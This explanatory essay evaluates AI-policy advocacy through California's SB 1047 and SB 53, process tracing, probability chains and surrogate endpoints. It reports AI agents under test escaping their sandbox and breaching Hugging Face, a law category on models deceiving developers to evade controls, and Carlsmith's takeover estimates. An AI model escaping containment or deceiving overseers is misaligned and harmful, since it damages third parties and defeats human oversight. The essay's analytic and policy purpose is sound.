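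All of these claims come from the groups themselves or from reporters counting results. An outside evaluator would need to interview people who saw the decision being made, as Patton's team did for the Supreme Court campaign. An easier outside check is to compare the wording of bills. The ACLU (2026) used computational methods and found that a 2024 bill in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act, was very similar to a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, and that a handful of bills each year from 2023 to 2025 resembled the same model. Tech Policy Press' *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* describes another model bill, which the software company Workday had reportedly promoted. Journalists had already linked it to six state bills, and the researchers found a seventh in Oklahoma.

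Two people rarely write the same long passage by chance, so a close match is strong evidence of where a text came from. It is weaker evidence of influence, since a legislator who already wanted a bill may have borrowed a convenient draft. Text matching also can't detect lobbying that got a clause deleted, and deletions mattered a great deal in California.

### A veto and a second bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

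A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes Newsom's reasons. He objected that the bill singled out large models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He then asked a group of experts how California should regulate such models, and they reported in June 2025.

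Wiener's second bill, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The bill protects whistleblowers and provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

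By early September 2025, legislators had narrowed SB 53 as well:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |

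They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### Who can claim the law?

Three groups sponsored SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the law as the end of a "multi-year campaign" that Wiener and the sponsors led. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) instead credits the expert group, blames the federal government for failing to act, and names none of the sponsors.

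The Economic Security Project (2025), an affiliate of one of the sponsors, also wrote that the law follows the experts' recommendations. This is stronger evidence for Newsom's account than his own statement, because people seldom give others credit that they could plausibly claim themselves.

But the experts' advice doesn't explain the whole law. They advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, but SB 53 has one. They stressed independent evaluation, but legislators removed the audits. CalCompute was already in SB 1047, which predates the expert group. The sponsors may also have influenced the law through the experts, since Newsom set up the group after vetoing a bill that advocates had helped bring to his desk. If he would not have set it up otherwise, the advocates contributed to the experts' influence, although they had not planned to. But Newsom had already ordered state agencies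 to study some AI risks in September 2023, so he might have asked for expert advice anyway.

The companies' attitude had changed too. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 and that a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed. A law that requires companies to continue their existing practices needs less advocacy to pass and probably has less effect.

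Newsom also needed Congress not to block state AI laws. The Senate rejected the moratorium about ten weeks before California's legislature passed SB 53. If the moratorium had passed, the state might have been unable to enforce the law. Newsom also had political reasons to sign a bill, because he had promised action in his veto message and New York's legislature had already sent its governor a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which she had not yet acted on. His office used the phrase "first-in-the-nation" three times in its announcement.

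All of these causes could have worked together. Process tracing needs a narrower claim, such as that Newsom would not have signed a law of this kind in 2025 without the three sponsors. The public evidence sorts roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Test | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsors were involved before the final votes, and the California Legislature (2025) lists them as the bill's source | Hoop | The claim passes, but so would many groups that made no difference |
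| Encode helped organise a letter to Newsom from more than 20 groups | Straw in the wind | Slight support, since groups also write letters about bills that would pass anyway |
| Newsom's office did not mention the sponsors | Straw in the wind | Slight evidence against, since governors like to take the credit |
| A private message in which Newsom's staff say a sponsor changed his mind | Smoking gun | None of the public statements above comes close to this |
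| A complete record of the talks between Newsom, Wiener, the sponsors and the companies | Doubly decisive | It would probably settle the question, if anybody kept one |

The sponsors clearly took part and can reasonably claim to have contributed, but the evidence doesn't show that Newsom would have refused to sign a similar bill without them. They may have had more effect on the bill's contents, for example by keeping CalCompute in it, which takes up much of Economic Security California Action's victory statement.

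The best public evidence of influence is for the bill's opponents. The committee's staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the cuts. The staff gave this official explanation at the time and had little reason to invent it. But it doesn't identify which opponent obtained which cut, and the main trade associations still wanted further changes.

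There is a similar document from Utah, where the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The letter's timing fits the bill's failure, and its recipient could stop the bill, so it is much better evidence of influence than a press release claiming credit. An evaluator would still want to ask the senators whether they had planned to pass the bill.

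### An invented document

Suppose an evaluator looks for the missing smoking gun in the California case. All the numbers here are hypothetical. The evaluator starts with a 0.3 probability that the sponsors were decisive. If they were, there is a 0.4 chance that a particular adviser to the governor wrote an email saying so. If they weren't, the chance of such an email is only 0.05, since the adviser might have exaggerated to please them. The evaluator finds the email:

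(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.4 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 3.4

Odds of 3.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.77. If the evaluator had searched and found no email, the probability would have fallen to about 0.21.

The result also depends on how the evaluator obtained the email. Suppose the sponsors exchanged messages with 20 officials and showed the evaluator only the most flattering reply. If the sponsors made no difference, and each official independently had a 0.05 chance of writing a reply like this one, the chance of at least one such reply is 0.64. If the sponsors were decisive, at least one is almost certain. The email then raises the probability that they were decisive from 0.3 to only about 0.4. An evaluator who relies on an advocacy group's own files should therefore ask to see the other replies as well.

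### The law's first serious test

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

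*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The law has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Each condition is open to dispute, and a company has to report to the state only if it concludes that all of them apply. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is backwards, because officials need a report to find out whether an incident was serious.

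KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena consider that less clear, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on another company.

The gap is partly a result of the bargaining in 2025. Before the September cuts, some categories did not require actual harm, so the July attack would have been more likely to qualify. Another cut ended the requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks from models they use only internally, as OpenAI was using one of the models involved. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state. Both changes affected what the law could do in its first serious test, but an evaluator who looked only at Newsom's signature would have missed them.

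Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which legislators can update as threats change. Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 said they had no regrets. All of them have reputations at stake in whether SB 1047 would have helped.

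An auditor might well have missed the previously unknown software flaw that the agents used to escape. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and an auditor with a duty to report might have disclosed it before July. So the case that SB 1047 would have led to earlier disclosure seems stronger than the case that it would have prevented the attack.

The public learned about the attack without SB 53. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI said that its agents were responsible and gave outside investigators access. But the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The law could have made a difference by requiring answers on both points.

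### Plans and surprises

An advocacy group that wrote a theory of change in late 2025 might have expected other states to copy California's law until Congress adopted something like it. This partly happened when New York and Illinois passed laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident, but as a result all three states had the same gap in July. Copying is usually a sign that a model law has succeeded, but in this case New York and Illinois copied a mistake before anyone had tested California's law.

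Laws also proved less permanent than a theory-of-change diagram suggests. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the department later joined a legal fight over Colorado's. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced its law with a version that dropped many of the safety and testing requirements, according to the privacy group EPIC. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the sequence. An evaluation that had recorded the 2024 law as a final result would have needed correcting.

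Opponents of AI regulation also got results they did not expect. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary, Public First spent $15 million to help him, and he lost in June. On any logic model this was a success for Leading the Future. But NDTV Profit reports that the defeat mobilised AI safety advocates, and that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after his employees protested. Bores said that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for a candidate for governor who then supported state AI regulation.

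If Bores's defeat did more for regulation than his victory would have done, Public First can't easily claim credit, since it had spent its $15 million trying to get him elected. A review of its grants would count the defeat as a failure despite the benefit.

Another surprise was that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower AI development. A campaign map that showed each company as a single opponent would have left these employees out, even though they have better information than most outsiders and their employers can't easily dismiss them as ignorant.

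### Did events or advocates move policy?

One view is that events influenced AI policy more than advocacy did. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the July attack they called for a stronger SB 53. California's attorney general opened an investigation. By the November election, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Advocates had been making the same arguments for years with much less effect.

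The national swing to Democrats is a particularly strong rival explanation for Public First's results. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that the swing carried Democrats to victory even in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. It also reports that both AI groups had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general-election races. The groups' primary spending may still have helped decide which Democrats were on the ballot.

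The other view is that events only help people who have a proposal ready. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, came out on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Drafting must have started before then. The bill uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and covers risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, all of which were in SB 53 before the cuts. This fits Kingdon's account, in which experts work out a proposal before a window opens.

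The bill's later history gives some support to each view. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties of these kinds on AI developers, a type of restriction EPIC had opposed since December 2025. On 19 November, 16 days after the election, one of the bill's two authors published an outline that would let states keep stronger laws. The election better explains the timing, because it changed the balance of power in Congress while EPIC's argument stayed the same. It doesn't explain why the author chose that compromise, and groups such as EPIC may have influenced the choice.

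So far, events have changed what people say about AI regulation much more than they have changed federal law. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) could not yet tell what Congress would do, and incoming committee leaders were already disagreeing about who should be in charge. The Democrats have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that HB 286's author plans to reintroduce the bill in Utah. If it passes with much the same text, that will be some evidence that it first failed because of politics rather than drafting.

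### Why a law is still an output

For the groups that campaigned for it, SB 53 was an outcome, because it changed what a government does. But their goal is to make a catastrophe less likely, and measured against that goal a law is closer to an output. A legislature can produce one by voting. What happens next is up to the companies and officials that the law is meant to affect:

law passed → companies assess and report risks → officials learn something new → somebody acts on it → lower risk

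Public evidence covers only the early steps of this chain. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the committee that analysed the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying. The state's emergency office has a confidential channel for reports, but the public can't request them, and even legislators' copies may have passages removed to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

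Companies could also comply fully without lowering the risk. Anthropic said that developers already did most of what SB 53 requires, which suggests that they might behave much the same without it. But it argued that competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that the law would stop them. This is plausible, since the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that four of them had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep those promises, but it requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. To credit the law, an evaluator would have to show that a company kept a safeguard it would otherwise have abandoned.

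Regulation may also move a danger instead of removing it. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to rules, so compliance can rise while the harm appears somewhere less visible. The paper has no data on how often this happens, and some rules clearly work. But the concern applies to a law that requires more public disclosure about released models than about those a company is still using internally.

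Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must send legislators an annual summary of critical safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. A total of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that a company didn't report an incident, or that something went wrong but, as in July, didn't count as a critical safety incident.

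## What a chain of probabilities assumes

The chain for SB 53 has five steps: the law passes, companies report risks, officials learn something new, somebody acts on it, and the risk falls. Suppose an analyst gives each step a 0.8 chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So a plan will probably fail even if each step looks likely to succeed. At the same odds, the chance of completing all 15 of Weiss's steps to a job would be less than 4%.

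The product rule gives the probability of a whole chain only if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. If the analyst estimates five steps separately and gives each a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from zero to 0.8. It is 0.8 if one cause, such as public alarm about AI, produces either all five steps or none of them, and zero if exactly one step fails in every possible case.

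To estimate the conditional probabilities, the analyst has to imagine a state where companies report honestly and officials learn from the reports, then ask whether anyone there would act. Politicians in that state probably take the issue seriously, so 0.9 might be reasonable for that step, even if 0.6 would be reasonable in a state where companies hide everything.

### Several routes to one goal

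A plan may also have more than one way to succeed. With two completely separate routes, each with five steps at 0.8, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.55

But routes often overlap. Suppose that SB 53 could reduce the risk through officials, who might order a company to fix a fault, or through insurers, who might charge careless companies more. Both routes need the law to pass, companies to report and the reports to be accurate. Only the last two steps of each route are separate, so the chance falls to:

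0.8³ × [1 − (1 − 0.8²)²] ≈ 0.45

More endings would help only a little, because the total cannot exceed 0.51, the chance that the three shared steps hold. Nanda's twenty arguments for interpretability are limited in the same way, since most of them depend on researchers explaining a large model correctly.

The analyst also has to know what the arrows mean. If three activities each have an independent 0.8 chance of working, the chance of reaching the goal is 0.51 if it needs all three and 0.99 if any one is enough. The unlabelled diagrams that Davies criticised could represent either case.

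### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks that people who split a claim into steps and multiply usually get an answer that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three reasons:

- People don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. The forecaster Nate Silver had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the last stages by how Trump looked at the start, not by how he would look after months of winning.
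- They forget that there may be other routes, so that some of the steps aren't necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities. Anyone who wants a claim to look unlikely can therefore add more steps.

The fallacy became a point of dispute over Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each step a probability that assumed the earlier ones:

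| Step, by 2070 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
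| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith discussed all three of Yudkowsky's reasons himself and called the figure a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the steps did not occur. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises and again got about 5%, but he had tried to keep his versions consistent, so the match is weak evidence for the figure. His low and high estimates for the six steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

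Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the multi-step format had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%, so six steps come to 1 in 64 and three steps to 1 in 8. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares put the risk at 77% using the three premises but only about 69% using the six steps, and he took the gap as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy as well.

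Soares's best argument is that the estimate depends on which outcome, catastrophe or survival, the analyst breaks into a chain of conditions. He described a case in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying illustrative chances of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. An analyst who accepted both this figure and the 5% estimate of catastrophe would have no account of the remaining 72.5%.

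Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside Soares's comments, answered that humanity might survive without all three. For example, a mediocre research community could solve an easy version of the problem. He thought his own steps were much closer to being necessary, because almost any story of this kind of catastrophe includes enormous damage and a complete loss of power. In his view, some claims require many separate things to happen, and a good argument should have as many steps as the claim needs. If a common cause makes several steps likely together, that cause should become a premise.

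He accepted part of the criticism. He was considering a higher figure for the fifth step, because a world in which AI causes a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The number of steps explains little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. On the same three premises, Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%. Their estimates differ nearly fivefold on just the last premise, that misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity. They disagree there about AI and about how well governments respond to warnings, and dividing the argument into steps helped to locate that disagreement.

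### When the story is too convincing

People make the opposite mistake when they hear a detailed story without any numbers. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes the conjunction fallacy, in which people think two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In one experiment, 68% of subjects ranked a prediction that President Reagan would both support unwed mothers and make a particular cut as more likely than a prediction that mentioned only one of these.

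The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky invented the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, a woman called Linda whose description fits the stereotype of a feminist. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, people who knew more statistics were about as likely to make the mistake as those who knew less.

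People can easily make this error with a theory of change because each extra detail makes the plan easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. Carlsmith noted that merging the steps doesn't solve the problem, because a short argument can hide how many things have to go right. Hewlett's 25% probability of reducing corruption in Nigeria covered a chain with three arrows. If the arrows were equally likely to hold, each would need a probability of 63%. If success depended on ten separate conditions, each would need about 87%, and anyone who finds that too hopeful would have reason to lower the 25%.

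A funder who reads a proposal as a story will probably overestimate its chance of success, while a sceptic who lists twelve conditions and gives each one 70% will put that chance at about 1%. The funder could make both estimates and examine why they differ.

### The surrogate paradox

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the goal follows if every link holds, but it may not, even if every link is true on average. Medical researchers often face this problem because they use surrogates, which are quick measurements that stand in for slower results. A trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate on average, and improving the surrogate helps patients on average, but the treatment harms them on average.

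Here is an invented example with 1,000 heart patients who take a drug and 1,000 similar patients who don't:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Steady heartbeat | 200 patients, 2% die | 800 patients, 6% die |
| Irregular heartbeat | 800 patients, 6% die | 200 patients, 10% die |
| Total deaths | 4 + 48 = 52 | 48 + 20 = 68 |

The drug gives many more patients a steady heartbeat, and patients with a steady heartbeat die less often in both columns. Deaths still rise from 52 to 68, because the drug also adds four percentage points to everyone's risk in some other way. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses cancer trials, gives lethal toxicity as an example of such a direct effect. Someone who knew only the death rates in the first column would expect deaths to fall from 52 to 28.

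The paradox can occur without any side effect if the two links hold for different people. Suppose a school moves its revision class from lunchtime to the end of the day. Eighty pupils who never came at lunchtime now attend, but they would have passed the exam anyway. Twenty who used to come must now go home to look after younger children, and they fail without the class. Attendance rises from 20 to 80. Attending also helps on average, since all 100 pupils would pass if everyone attended and only 80 if nobody did. But the number who pass falls from 100 to 80.

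A close correlation between the surrogate and the result is no protection, as VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, points out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- Whether or not people get the treatment, those with a better surrogate do at least as well.
- The treatment improves the surrogate, or at least doesn't worsen it, across its whole range.
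- Among people with the same surrogate result, those who got the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

Both examples meet the first two conditions but fail the third. Among patients with a steady heartbeat, for instance, 6% die with the drug and 2% without it. Researchers normally need data on the final result to check the third condition, but they chose a surrogate to avoid waiting for those data.

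### A trial of heart drugs

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, showed how much harm a plausible chain can do. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled. These can develop into a rhythm that kills the patient. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so the theory was:

drug → fewer irregular beats → fewer sudden deaths

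Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes the design. In June 1987, 27 clinical centres began to enrol people who had survived a heart attack. Each patient first took a drug openly, so that doctors could see whether it worked. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Because the first link had already held for everyone in the main trial, it tested the rest of the chain.

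In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final count for these two drugs, after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats, which they were supposed to prevent, with 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The researchers didn't know why. They continued to test moricizine until August 1991, then stopped that part early as well because of excess deaths.

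A clinic that monitored only its patients' extra heartbeats would have thought the treatment was working. A theory of change with one indicator per link has the same weakness, because every indicator can improve while the program does harm in a way the diagram doesn't show.

Philosophers usually cite these drugs as proof that doctors should trust trials over explanations of how a treatment works. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection by Holman, who thinks the standard account leaves out the drug companies' financial interests. He sees the episode as a massive case of sponsorship bias, and says it doesn't give enough reason to rank statistical evidence above explanations of how a treatment works. If he is right, it matters who supplies the explanation, and in a grant application that is usually the organisation asking for the money.

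### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also stop working because people start trying to raise the number. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Suppose a charity trains 100 unemployed people, and 50 have a job after three months and 40 after a year. The three-month figure is a good early sign, so a funder starts paying the charity for each trainee in work at that point. Staff spend less time teaching and more time finding employers who will take someone on for three months. Of the next 100 trainees, 70 have a job after three months but only 35 after a year.

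The indicator has risen by 40% while the result has got worse. The new arrangement fails the third condition for avoiding the surrogate paradox, because a trainee with a job at three months is now less likely to keep it. The funder can't learn this from last year's data, because nobody had a reason to arrange short jobs then. The police forces Gasper describes responded to their targets in the same way, by solving invented crimes on paper.

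Similarly, if California officials began judging companies by how few critical safety incidents they reported, companies would have a reason to interpret the definition even more narrowly. Funders can reduce the problem by also checking a measure that doesn't affect payment, such as outcomes for a sample of trainees after a year, but they then have to wait for the results.

### Links that can do harm

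A link that fails may do nothing, or it may make matters worse. The expected value of a chain whose last link could backfire is:

expected value = *R* × (*p* × benefit − *q* × harm)

*R* is the chance that the earlier links hold, and *p* and *q* are the chances that the last one then helps or harms. In this example, four earlier links at 0.8 make *R* about 0.41, and the benefit and the harm are both 100 units:

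| Last link | Expected value | If the first four links were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% helps, 20% does nothing | 33 | 80 |
| 80% helps, 20% harms | 25 | 60 |
| 40% helps, 60% harms | −8 | −20 |

In the last row, the program does more harm if its staff get better at the early steps. If a clinic had used encainide to suppress extra heartbeats in more patients, more patients would probably have died. Likewise, if critics are right that the 45Q tax credit increases emissions, any money that made it more likely to pass did harm.

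An evaluator who wants to know why a program failed can check the links in order. A planner should start with the link most likely to do harm, even if it is the last. Muehlhauser's doubts about regulation and Greaves's about the distant future both concerned possible harm, but a link inside the diagram can sometimes be tested. CAST showed in less than two years that two of its drugs were harmful.

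### How good are the estimates?

We can test directly whether people can estimate these links by collecting their forecasts before a trial or a grant and comparing them with the results. GiveWell's lookbacks do this on a small scale. Its forecasts for chlorine dispensers and vaccination payments were wrong by a factor of two or three, in opposite directions, mostly because of people's behaviour and the cost of the work. MIRI's yearly forecasts of its own research are another small test, but both organisations judged their own results.

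Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over a long chain, but consistent optimism compounds. If the true chance of each link is 0.8 and the planner always estimates 0.9, the planner will give a five-link plan a 59% chance of success when the true chance is 33%. Over 15 links, the planner's estimate is almost six times the true chance.

Kaufman defends estimating step by step, partly because it makes people think about everything that has to happen. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could someday revive a frozen body an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had wanted the answer to be high, but he admitted that vague "other" reasons for failure added up to 75% in his first version. He also pointed out that two bad examples can't show whether a method usually fails.

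His own evidence comes from businesses that estimate what share of people will complete each step toward a purchase. He says these estimates are fairly accurate, and much better than a single guess at the overall share, though he gives no figures. The comparison suits GiveWell's nets better than a forecast of AI catastrophe. A business can count thousands of customers at every step and correct its estimates within weeks, but nobody has ever seen any of the last three steps in Carlsmith's argument happen. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

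People who work on such problems can still test themselves on the early links. Anyone who thinks SB 53 will make companies report serious incidents could predict how many reports the state's first summary, due from January 2027, will contain. An accurate forecast would be some evidence that they understand how companies respond to the law, but hardly any that the reports make a catastrophe less likely.
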